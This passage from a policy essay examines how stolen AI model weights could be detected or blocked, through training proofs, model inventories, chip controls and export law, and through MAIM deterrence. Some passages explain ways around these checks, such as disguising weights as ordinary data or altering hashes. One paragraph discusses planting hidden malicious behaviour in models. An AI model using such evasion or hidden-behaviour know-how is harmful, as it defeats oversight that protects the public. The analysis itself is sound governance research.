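None of these replay methods establishes who trained the weights. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose a way for a developer to prove that it did. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Before training, the developer would publish hashes of its starting weights, data and model design. During the run, it would publish hashes of intermediate results, while independent taps hashed the traffic between machines. An auditor could then choose steps at random, and the developer would have to prove that it had carried them out as declared. The proofs would form a chain from the starting weights to the finished model.

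A thief couldn't produce that chain afterwards, because the hashes and tap records have to be made during the run. The real developer could therefore prove the model's origin without comparing it with anyone else's weights. But the chain begins with whatever weights the developer commits to, so a thief could commit to the stolen ones and truthfully prove a little further training. To prevent this, inspectors would still need a rule like Shavit's that every run must start from verifiably random numbers.

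Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a usable proof of concept about 36 months after their June 2026 paper, if researchers make coordinated progress on 13 open problems. That would be too late for models that already exist. The riskiest problem is proving backpropagation, the calculation of corrections to the weights, at a serious scale. If that fails, researchers would have to rethink the protocol. The first version would cover only dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It would leave out mixture-of-experts models such as V3, and the reinforcement learning that developers use to teach models to reason.

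The published figures for these methods are hard to compare, but they show which ones inspectors could try now. AUC measures how well a test separates two groups, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Tested on | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with a shared seed (Karvonen and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-30B and others | None for the operator | Detects 4-bit rounding within 300 tokens, AUC above 0.999 |
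| Replay with compressed internal values (Karvonen and colleagues) | Six combinations of model and settings | A few extra bytes per token | Detects 4-bit rounding within 2 tokens, AUC above 0.999 |
| Exact recomputation (Cankaya) | Qwen 3 4B | One logged number per pass, plus slow emulation for the inspector | Predicts results to the last bit on several types of Nvidia chip |
| Zero-knowledge proof of inference (zkLLM, which Cankaya discusses) | A 13-billion-parameter Llama model | 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove one pass | Proves a close approximation of the chip's arithmetic |
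| Zero-knowledge proof of training (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | No complete prototype | Estimated 2% to 10% of the training cost | None yet |

### Whose model is it?

These checks could support a model inventory. Each entry would give a model's name, a hash of its weights, its test results, the sites that run it, and a record of its training. Inspectors would sample the work at those sites and check that a listed model had done it. This could expose a stolen model that its holder had left off the list or passed off as a different one.

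It is much weaker against a holder who lists the stolen model as its own. A whitelist doesn't solve this if approval depends on passing a standard set of safety tests, which Cankaya gives as a possible condition, because a copy of a safe model would pass the same tests as the original. Another of Cankaya's sample rules would help more. It would require developers to register hashes of every saved version of a model and of its training data during training. A holder would then have to explain why a complete model had appeared in the inventory with no earlier versions.

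For older models, inspectors would need to compare the suspect weights themselves with the victim's, because registered hashes would expose only an exact copy. This looks technically manageable. Light fine-tuning should leave most weights close to their old values, and a program on a trusted cluster could measure the similarity and report only whether the models match.

Getting both files into the same cluster is harder. The victim has to suspect a particular model, admit the theft to a rival and bring its most valuable file into a facility that contains the rival's machines. Cankaya warns that even a leak of a few bits could matter in such a facility. The accused state also has to agree, and it could reasonably suspect that the accusation is a pretext for examining its best model.

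A match would not show who had copied whom, but a training transcript could if the victim had kept one. Developers who want this protection therefore have to start saving records before they know of any theft, and guard those records as carefully as the weights.

### People as a separate check

Neither Shavit nor Baker and colleagues claim to control every copy of a model. Shavit argues that enforcing rules on small-scale use would mean policing people's personal computers, which he considers unacceptable. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about government overreach, though they admit that a frontier model might be dangerous even in a small deployment. They think cable taps and functions inside the chips might eventually cover such deployments by keeping weights encrypted so that only monitored chips could use them. That would protect a model before a theft but wouldn't recover a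 copy already outside the system.

Baker and colleagues also argue that inspectors don't have to rely on technology alone. Interviews and whistleblowers work surprisingly well against a company that claims a stolen model as its own. By their count, OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta named 529 to Llama 3, and Google named 1,254 to Gemini. A company with a model of that class should be able to introduce inspectors to the people who built it. Under the proposed whistleblower programmes, employees could also confidentially review some of their employer's declarations. Engineers who saw a declared model that none of them had worked on would know something was wrong, and the company would have to persuade all of them to keep quiet or lie convincingly in interviews.

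A dozen vetted intelligence officers with a hidden copy of a model don't need to invent a training team, because they declare nothing. Even in larger projects, Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people who could reveal the secret, though some human managers and data-centre staff might remain.

Unlike the other layers, national intelligence doesn't need the suspect's cooperation. A spy or an intercepted message might reveal a theft that no inspector could have found, and identify the model the victim should ask about. If the copy is in a declared data centre, inspectors can then sample the centre's records or compare weights. But if it is on 16 chips in an intelligence agency's basement, the victim's government may know about the theft and have no declared site to inspect.

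## Controls built into chips

A function built into a chip stays with it, even in a data centre that inspectors don't know about. Researchers have proposed several such functions, called hardware-enabled mechanisms. Some control who has chips, and these limit every use of a chip, including running a stolen model, but only for people who aren't supposed to have the chip. Others control what chips do, and would have to identify a stolen model to stop it from running.

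### Checking where a chip is

In a location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond must be within 100 kilometres. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer. The chip signs its reply with a secret key. Scher and Thiergart consider this key the main weak point, because anyone who extracts it could have another computer answer from a permitted place.

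Location verification can place a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The check can't show who is using the chip or which model is running on it. A stolen model would run normally on a chip in a permitted country. It would also run on a smuggled chip, although missing or odd replies to the location check might lead investigators to the chip's owner.

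Location checks could still make it harder for a thief to get chips. But running a model like V3 takes only 16 chips, and researchers expect about a million advanced chips to remain untraced, enough in principle to run about 60,000 copies.

### Licences that run out

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes a different control, a licence that the owner has to keep renewing. A regulator signs a message that gives each chip an allowance of computation. The chip tracks how much it has used and halts when the allowance runs out.

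The count includes inference as well as training. But the design only switches chips on or off, so running a stolen model would use up the allowance like any other work. A thief with licensed chips could then renew the license.

Licences would help more once investigators knew which chips the thief was using. The regulator could refuse the next renewal, and the chips would stop without anyone entering the building or identifying the model. With monthly licences, the thief could use the chips for at most another month. Shorter licences would stop a thief sooner but leave honest owners more exposed to an outage if a renewal did not arrive.

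### Limits on clusters and on training

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a RAND idea called "fixed set", which would restrict a chip's networking so that nobody could combine many chips into a large cluster. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that such limits still allow smaller-scale training and inference. This helps a thief as much as lawful users, and the same is true of the slow connections between pods. Even a cluster limited to eight H100s would have enough memory to hold V3 at half a byte per weight.

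A chip could also have separate modes for training and inference, with the training mode locked until a regulator permits it. Scher and Thiergart list inference-only chips among the technologies that need early development. They are difficult to design because training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. A stolen model is already trained, so it would run in inference mode without a permit. The lock would keep the thief from retraining the model on those chips, but the thief could remove its refusals on a few older chips and then copy the altered model to the locked ones.

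### A processor that enforces rules

FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, is a more general design. It puts a secure processor beside the AI chip to enforce rules that several governments could agree on. Scher and Thiergart say the processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with a declared workload, or control which other chips the AI chip exchanges data with. An enclosure could destroy the chip if it detected tampering.

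Whether a FlexHEG processor would stop a thief from running stolen weights depends on the rule it enforces. A limit on training compute wouldn't stop the thief, who isn't training anything. If the rule required the memory to match a declared model, the thief could declare the stolen model as their own, as they could with a model inventory. Unlike the sampling schemes, though, a FlexHEG processor could apply the rule at a site inspectors didn't know about.

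### Chips that run only approved models

The strictest rule would let a chip run only weights that an authority had approved. The authority would sign a hash of the file, and the chip's secure processor would check the signature before loading the weights. Hashing DeepSeek-V3 at two gigabytes per second would take less than six minutes.

A chip that checks only whether an authority has signed a model will also run a stolen copy of a signed model, because an exact copy has the same hash. To prevent this, the signature would have to name the chips that may run the model. The thief would then need a new signature for its own chips, or a way around the check.

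Someone could evade a chip control that allows only approved weights by disguising the weights as other data. Weights are just numbers in memory, so a program approved for weather forecasting might load them as if they were weather data. The authority would therefore have to approve programs as well. Scher and Thiergart suggest something similar for testing models, using a protected part of the chip that runs only code both sides have approved. This requirement is modest for an occasional test, but applying it to every job would largely end the use of these chips as general-purpose computers.

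If chips run only signed models, someone also has to sign them. If developers sign their own models, a thief can pose as a developer. If Nvidia signs them, a chipmaker decides which models its customers can use, and if the US government does, foreign customers need its permission. An international body would be easier to accept, but setting one up would require a treaty.

The authority could sign each open-weight model for all chips, but users constantly modify these models, and every modified version has a new hash. If the authority approved modified versions automatically, a thief could present a stolen model as one of them. For private models, the developer could submit only the hash and keep the weights secret. The authority would then be unable to check the model it was signing, and a thief could round the stolen weights slightly and register the new hash as that of its own model. If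 the authority asked for the weights instead, its collection would be as tempting to steal as the one under MIRI's draft treaty.

Training is another problem because the weights change at every step. The most practical answer may be for the secure processor to sign weights it has computed itself, starting from an approved model or from verifiably random numbers. Honest developers would then not need to request approval each time the weights change, and a thief's file would not have come from such a processor. But existing models have no such signatures, so somebody would have to review them separately.

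Much of the burden would fall on users. A university group that makes dozens of fine-tuned versions a week would have to wait for approvals or use only the approved software. Exempting small files would spare most users, but V3 spread over 16 chips takes up only 42 gigabytes on each, so the size limit would have to apply to the total across all the chips.

| Mechanism | Stolen model on a lawfully held chip | Stolen model on a smuggled chip |
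|---|---|---|
| Location check | Runs | Runs, but the chip may attract attention |
| Renewable licence | Runs while the owner can renew | Stops when the licence runs out |
| Cluster-size limit | Runs if it fits within the limit | Same |
| Inference-only mode | Runs, but the thief can't retrain it there | Same |
| FlexHEG with a training limit | Runs | Same |
| Approved weights and programs, tied to chips | Blocked unless the thief obtains approval | Blocked |

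The table assumes that the functions work and that the thief hasn't disabled them.

### What Congress may require

Congress is close to requiring the weakest of these controls. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, targets smuggling. In June 2026, Huizenga offered a version of it as an amendment to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). This version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. The mechanism would have to show whether anyone had illegally diverted the chip to a country such as China. Location checks based on signal delay would qualify, but so would periodic audits or statements from a trusted company, so a chip might not need any new function. Chips inside the United States would be exempt.

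The Act would not cover a stolen model running on an exported chip that stays in its authorized location. Supporters who talk about theft mean chip theft. In a statement from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, John Moolenaar said the Act would "make it harder to steal from us" by checking chips' locations and denying adversaries computing power.

One provision would let the department keep a record of every exported chip's location and current end-user, which could still help investigators after a model theft. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) argues that this record should be compulsory because it could also help verify a treaty. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, raises other sensible objections to the committee's March version. Owners could move chips before a scheduled audit, and stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until about four years after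 the Act passed. The March version says the final rule "includes" a duty to report failed checks and tampering, but the June version weakens this to "may include".

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would need ten full-time staff and cost $12 million through 2031, a small staff and budget for overseeing a global trade in chips.

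Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed several chip measures for the defence bill on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach three bills. These are the Chip Security Act; the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; and the MATCH Act, which would restrict chipmaking equipment. Negotiators had not yet released the final text.

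Nvidia was the first to act, announcing on 30 November that it would require its Fleet Intelligence software for "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, outside the United States. It gave no start date. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software assesses location from server readings and communication delays. It also monitors the chips' health and uses cryptography to verify their integrity, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). None of these functions identifies the AI model running on the chips.

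Fleet Intelligence already covers over 100,000 GPUs, but that is only about 0.5% of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten counted. Its deployment weakens the claim made in March by the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, that the Act's tracking requirements are "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia staff privately told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU.

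### Old chips, Chinese chips and tampering

Chips last for years, and most of those now in use lack these functions. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia supports the signed self-reports behind Fleet Intelligence only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not on the H100. Supporters say engineers can retrofit older chips. *Near-Term Enforcement* aims for a licence system that regulators could introduce within a year, ideally through a firmware update. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then attach it to existing chips. Retrofitting could work for cloud companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia, but an intelligence agency with a stolen model would not install the update.

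China also makes its own chips, and American law can't require built-in controls on those. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the Act, quotes former US official Chris McGuire, who says the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and that the gap will reach seventeen times by 2027. That gap is a serious handicap for a training run that needs 100,000 American chips, but it matters much less to someone who already has the weights. V3 runs on 16 Huawei chips, and 17 times as many would be only 272.

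A state could also break the controls on American chips. Baker and colleagues describe the security problems of on-chip verification as severe and unsolved. Manufacturers can fix some flaws in firmware, but usually not flaws in the hardware itself, so a hardware flaw could mean replacing millions of chips.

The cost of breaking the controls also depends on how many chips have to be unlocked. Suppose the laboratory work to unlock one chip costs $10,000. Unlocking 100,000 chips for a training run would cost $1 billion, while unlocking 16 to run a stolen model would cost $160,000. Tamper resistance that is strong enough to prevent a secret training run may therefore be far too weak to stop someone from running a stolen model.

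### Backdoors and the power to switch chips off

Nvidia opposes such controls with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* responds that the Act explicitly forbids these things, which slightly overstates the text. The June version says that nothing in it directs the department to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functionality, such as a kill switch, which is weaker than a ban. The response is still fair for location checks, which don't stop the chip and may reveal only its approximate location.

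A chip that halts unless a regulator keeps renewing its licence has a kill switch, whatever its designers call it. A regulator could use it against a country for reasons unrelated to AI safety, and a hacker who stole the signing key could issue licences to anyone. Enforcing rules about what chips do raises more privacy problems than checking their location, because something has to examine the customer's model or code.

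These powers could also drive buyers away. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location checks would let officials approve more exports, so fewer countries would turn to Chinese chips. Licences might do the opposite, since a government that fears Washington could switch off its data centres has good reason to buy from Huawei. Beijing already objects to the milder measures. In July it called the move to add the three bills to the defence package a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

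Supporters' best answer is to divide the power. *Near-Term Enforcement* allows for signatures from more than one regulator, and FlexHEG could enforce rules that several governments had approved. If both the United States and China had to sign every renewal, either could stop the other's chips by not signing. If one signature were enough, a state that had stolen a model could keep renewing the licences for its own chips. Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which each side sees the other's licence requests but can't refuse them. Neither state could then switch off the other's chips, but a victim that identified the thief's chips in the requests would need another way to stop them.

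## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

A state that can't switch off a rival's chips might still threaten to wreck them. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper published in March 2025, proposed a doctrine based on that threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, wrote the paper. In its simplest form, MAIM requires no treaty or help from the rival, but a state has to know that its rival is doing something worth attacking.

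### The threat and the ladder

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state with sole access to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every field, could develop new weapons so quickly that even nuclear deterrence might fail. If that state lost control of the system, everyone else would be in danger too. Its rivals therefore have strong reasons to stop the project early. They also have the means, because frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to be easily put underground, and security at most AI companies is lax. Since every state knows this, the theory goes, none will risk an open bid for dominance.

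MAIM's name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, but under MAIM states threaten to stop a project before it succeeds rather than to take revenge after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

*Superintelligence Strategy* arranges the possible attacks on an escalation ladder. States begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run. They can then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI. Starting with the milder steps gives the rival a chance to back down.

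The paper's example of an escalation ladder includes stealing weights as an act of covert sabotage. Theft damages nothing, but it reduces the victim's lead. The paper also has a chapter on nonproliferation, which is meant to keep weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors. The two positions are consistent as long as the thief is a major power and nobody steals the weights from it in turn. But an agency that has copied a model may guard it less well than the company that made it.

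States would rely on spies, satellite images of data centres and, in time, inspections to decide when to attack. The threat of sabotage is supposed to give them the leverage to demand those inspections. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, a co-author of MIRI's draft treaty, argues that this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't see, yet it would have to make the threat before being allowed to inspect.

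### Attacking a model that has copies

Suppose an intelligence agency copies a rival state's best model and runs it on a few hundred chips in buildings the agency already owns. To stop this by sabotage, the rival state has to detect the project, judge it dangerous, find a target, disable it, and have some reason to expect it to stay disabled.

A spy agency that steals a model's weights has built no new data centre and done no long training run, so the usual signs are missing. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold warns that states watching compute, chips and data centres may miss other kinds of progress. Arnold's example is DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. A stolen model would be even harder to notice, because a spy agency is unlikely to publish it as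 DeepSeek published R1.

If a spy does find the agency's machines, the theft helps the victim in one way, because the victim can test its own copy of the model instead of guessing what the agency has. It still won't know what the agency uses the model for or how much further training has improved it. MIRI points out that post-training and added software can extend a model's abilities in ways that even its developers don't fully foresee.

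There may also be no single event that settles the question. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute, American and British weather aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive samples in specially designed paper filters. Some senior American officials still refused to believe it. Loading stolen model weights onto chips releases no material that an aircraft could collect.

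Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. An agency that has stolen a model has only a few sites, but they look like ordinary offices and server rooms, so an attacker might hit the wrong one. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states build their data centres in remote areas, where an attack would not kill civilians. But an agency may keep its machines at its headquarters in the capital, and few governments would regard a missile strike there as limited sabotage.

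A cyberattack would be less provocative, but a private model can run on a machine with no internet connection. Stuxnet, a computer worm, reached offline computers at an Iranian enrichment plant and damaged centrifuges there, but according to MIRI's essay it probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. MIRI expects AI hardware to be a harder target when it is spread over several sites and comes from different makers.

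Even a completely successful attack on a data centre would not destroy weights copied elsewhere, and a file the size of V3's fits on one ordinary hard drive. An attack on an unfinished training run destroys whatever progress the developer hasn't saved, and MIRI notes that developers can resume from the last good version. The agency has a finished model, so it would lose no progress. It needs 16 chips to resume work. To prevent that, the attacker would have to keep it away from every small set of chips in the country for as long as the model was worth running.

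Sabotage works better against larger operations. An agency that lost 10,000 chips might need months to replace them, and until then it could make only limited use of the surviving copy of the weights.

Hidden malicious behaviour trained into a model is one kind of sabotage that is copied along with the weights when they are stolen. Delaney suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China could plant such behaviour in American models during training, or merely claim to have done so, and so make the United States afraid to use them for military purposes. A developer could try to deter thieves in the same way, by planting such behaviour in its own model before anyone steals it. Even a false claim to have done so might make an agency that stole the model hesitate to trust it with weapons design or automated research, but it might also make the developer's customers hesitate.

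### A red line that concerns use

Defenders of MAIM can answer that they never proposed attacking everyone who holds a strong model. Their main red line is an "intelligence recursion", which Hendrycks and Khoja define as fully autonomous AI research and development, not research in which AI assists people. In a recursion, a huge fleet of AIs would design the next generation of AI. A recursion uses finished models, so a thief who started one would cross the same line as the developer who trained the model, even though theft hides the training run.

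Whether this answer works depends on how visible the fleet would be. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human pace. There are at least two ways to convert human pace into tokens, which is necessary to estimate how many chips the fleet would need.

A person who writes about 4,300 words in an eight-hour day averages 0.2 tokens per second. A hundred times that is 20 tokens per second, the speed DeepSeek's users got in early 2025. But AI models also write out their reasoning, which people mostly keep in their heads. If human thought runs at about the speed of speech, or three tokens per second, 100 times human pace is 300 tokens per second.

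10,000 researchers × 20 tokens per second = 200,000 tokens per second

10,000 researchers × 300 tokens per second = 3,000,000 tokens per second

The table converts these totals into the number of chips needed for a model the size of V3. It uses the same output per chip and the same allowance for long requests as the earlier estimate for 3,000 agents.

| Length of each request | Fleet writing 200,000 tokens per second | Fleet writing 3 million tokens per second |
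|---|---|---|
| Like a chat | 190 chips, 0.2 MW | 2,800 chips, 3.6 MW |
| 25,000 tokens | 620 chips, 0.8 MW | 9,300 chips, 12 MW |
| 128,000 tokens | 7,500 chips, 9.5 MW | 112,000 chips, 143 MW |

These numbers could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The fast fleet would need more chips than the table gives, because a chip that writes 300 tokens per second for one agent can serve fewer agents at once. A larger model would also require more chips, while newer chips or agents that reread the same text would reduce the number.

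Satellite detection needs a site to draw about 10 megawatts. Four of the six fleets in the table draw less than that, one draws slightly more, and only the largest draws far more. The copies can also work at separate sites, so even the 143-megawatt fleet could be split among fifteen sites of just under 10 megawatts each, although someone would still have to buy 112,000 chips.

Researchers need to run experiments as well as think. If each of the 10,000 had one eight-chip machine for this, the fleet would need another 80,000 chips and about 100 megawatts of power. An intelligence agency that had so far used a few hundred chips could not easily hide that, or the eventual training of the new model the fleet had designed. So a commenter who defended MAIM beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay was probably right that a recursion would be "discernible", at least if an agency had to build the whole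 project from scratch.

The fleet is much harder to tell apart from a company's other work if the company already has the hardware. Google's services handle 400 times as many tokens as the faster fleet would write, so a company of that size could run the fleet alongside its public services without much change in its total power use. Both would use the same kind of chips for inference, and the experiments would look like those that every AI developer runs.

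A data centre serving the public might look slightly different from one running AIs that do research. A public service needs fewer machines at night, whereas AI researchers would work around the clock, but a company can fill the quiet hours with other work, as DeepSeek did. A data centre that used a lot of power while exchanging little data with the outside world might also look suspicious, but many firms now run agents on internal work, which could produce the same pattern. *Superintelligence Strategy* asks states to find ways to distinguish dangerous projects from acceptable ones, to "reduce the risk of maiming datacenters that merely run consumer-facing AI services". Telling them apart would take an inspector, an informant or a hacker who could read the agents' instructions.

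In one important case, theft could shorten the warning that foreign agencies get before a rival state starts the recursion, in which AI does AI research on its own. Suppose a large AI company in that state has 100,000 chips, but its models are not good enough to do research alone. Without theft, it would have to train a better model first, and foreign agencies might notice the training run and have months to prepare. If it stole a better model instead, it could load the weights onto chips it already owns and start the recursion within days. Satellite images would show no change to its buildings. The agencies' first warning would be the recursion itself, which is when they are supposed to attack under MAIM.

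MIRI already thought that a line at automated research left "little margin for error". The step from acceptable work, such as autonomous programming, to a decisive advantage could be very short, and a state could take it in increments too small for any one of them to justify an attack. The difference between directing AI agents, as leading developers now mostly do, and merely watching them is who approves the next experiment, which photographs can't show.

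Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections, going from recursion to superintelligence takes months to years, which leaves time for sabotage. They also argue that red lines don't have to be exact. American generals have said they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how devastating it would have to be, and no rival has tested them. States could clarify the line in talks, and could use mild sabotage to signal that a rival had crossed it. This is a good answer to the complaint about vagueness, but it doesn't help a state that hasn't detected the activity it would object to.

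### Theft as a way to keep rivals level

Theft might also make attacks unnecessary. The commenter who called it a kind of sabotage argued that the danger to a state comes from the gap between its AI and its rival's, so two very capable powers can be safe from each other if neither is far ahead. States that expect theft to keep the gap small have less reason to attack.

Delaney applies the same logic to China. If China could keep stealing American weights well into a period of automated research, the United States might never gain a large lead, and China would have no need to sabotage anything. This is one of Delaney's reasons to doubt that MAIM describes what will happen. The overall estimate is about 25%, from three steps:

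0.7 (China expects to lose nearly all its power) × 0.6 (it responds with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months) × 0.6 (the United States backs down) ≈ 0.25

Hendrycks and Khoja come close to agreeing about theft. They write that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' work or stealing their best models. Theft would then serve as a safety valve, and perfect security at American laboratories could be dangerous. (Security good enough to keep out spies would also blind the states that MAIM expects to watch one another.)

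The argument holds even if the theft stays secret, because the state most tempted to attack is the one falling behind. If that state stole the weights, it can run its rival's model and measure what the model can do, so it learns more than it could from any satellite.

But having the same model doesn't make two states equal. Delaney notes that a shortage of chips could still hold China back. A state with a tenth of its rival's chips could run about a tenth as many AI researchers, and they would share a much smaller stock of hardware for experiments. The commenter also recognised that if progress accelerates during a recursion, a lag of a few weeks could become a large difference in capability. The thief would have to keep stealing, and a single improvement in the victim's security could leave the thief far behind with little time to react, which is when its incentive to attack would be strongest.

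Theft also doesn't reduce the danger that a state will lose control of its AI. MAIM is meant to stop a reckless recursion whoever starts it, and Hendrycks and Khoja think that even allies would have reason to fear one. Each successful theft adds another government that could start one, so the countries that stole nothing would be no safer and would have another leading AI state to worry about.

Arnold observes in AI Frontiers that there is a fine line between spying to monitor a rival's progress and stealing its secrets to get there first. A company that finds intruders in its network may not know whether they came to watch, to copy the weights or to tamper with them. MAIM's defenders might tolerate all three as low rungs of the escalation ladder, but the company's government may see them as preparations for an attack.

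Theft seems most likely to stabilize a rivalry while AI improves gradually and the thief has a comparable number of chips. Wildeford and Delaney thought in 2025 that China was about six months behind the United States, and under those conditions a stolen model might have removed much of China's fear. A stolen model offers far less reassurance once AI is recursively improving itself, which is the emergency MAIM was designed for.

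### Would states attack anyway?

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. They judge that MAIM lacks four of them, including clear red lines and clear visibility, and that the other three are in doubt. Hendrycks and Khoja object that some of these features belong to a doctrine of retaliation. They argue that a state that sabotages a project to stop it doesn't have to strike back after an attack, and that the fear of sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who did it.

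On visibility they have a broader answer. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. States that can't see what their rivals are doing may attack early or by mistake, and the doctrine's ladder, talks and inspections are meant to make that less likely. (Hendrycks is editor-in-chief of AI Frontiers, which published both Arnold's criticism and this reply.)

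The reply is right that MAIM did not create the problem, since a hidden copy would be just as hidden if nobody had ever written about MAIM. The doctrine also never claimed that states could already see everything they needed to. But the reply offers no solution to a state that wants to deter a thief. Inspections would solve the problem only if someone could say which building to inspect.

Analysts also disagree about whether the doctrine would make states more likely to attack. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other's AI programme almost to the point of paranoia. Secret theft would add to the suspicion, because a government that knew its weights might have leaked could never rule out a hidden project. If it attacked on suspicion, it might destroy an unrelated data centre and leave the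 stolen copy untouched. Wildeford and Delaney add that the attack might provoke severe retaliation. They read the 2018 American nuclear posture review as leaving open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

Some critics want a different basis for stability. MIRI would set the red line earlier, at the production of advanced chips and their concentration in data centres, long before anyone could run automated research. These are easier to monitor, and limiting them would also restrict how many copies of a stolen model a thief could run. A small group could still keep using a model that already exists.

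Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, gather as much intelligence as possible on each other's progress, keep investing so that neither falls far behind, and prepare their societies for AI-enabled attacks and accidents. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven steps, so that no single step gives one side total dominance. If he is right, one stolen model matters less, because it brings the thief only part of the way to superintelligence.

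Mazarr's plan would protect American AI from attack by hiding, dispersing and hardening parts of it. If China did the same, American spies would see less of China's programme, even though the plan calls for them to learn more about it. Hidden, scattered hardware would also be a convenient place to run a stolen model. Under MAIM, projects would instead stay visible and vulnerable.

Of the alternatives, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes the one that depends least on knowing who has which model. Frelinger and Mueller, writing for RAND, start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a less demanding goal than superintelligence. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled military capabilities, however the technology develops, rather than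 try to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

A defence against an AI-enabled cyberattack works equally well whether the attacker trained the model or stole it. It does not stop the theft, or a distant project in which AI recursively improves itself, and the defender has to guess what the attacks will look like. A government that learned of a theft would have to guess less, because it could test its defences against the original model.

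## Nuclear safeguards and technology acquired by transfer

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a similar problem for decades. The international system for detecting secret weapons programmes focused on how nuclear material was produced and handled, but several states advanced by buying designs, parts or finished weapons abroad.

### What inspectors counted

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), known as safeguards. The standard terms date from the early 1970s and are set out in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, usually called by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Under these terms, a state accepts safeguards on all the uranium, plutonium and similar material in its peaceful nuclear activities. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's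 *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the objective as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". A significant quantity is roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, such as eight kilograms of plutonium.

Nuclear safeguards are a kind of bookkeeping. A state declares its sites and stocks, and inspectors measure the material and compare it with the records. If someone removes eight kilograms of plutonium, the measured stock will be eight kilograms below the recorded amount. Chip tracking would be the counterpart for AI.

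The agreement also covered undeclared material, but in practice inspectors mostly went where a state had declared something. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme despite having such an agreement. The accounts also depend on continued access. *Grossi* (Mohammed, 2026) reported a warning from Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" about Iran's enriched uranium. Iranian officials said that bomb damage blocked access to the underground sites.

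### Libya's purchases

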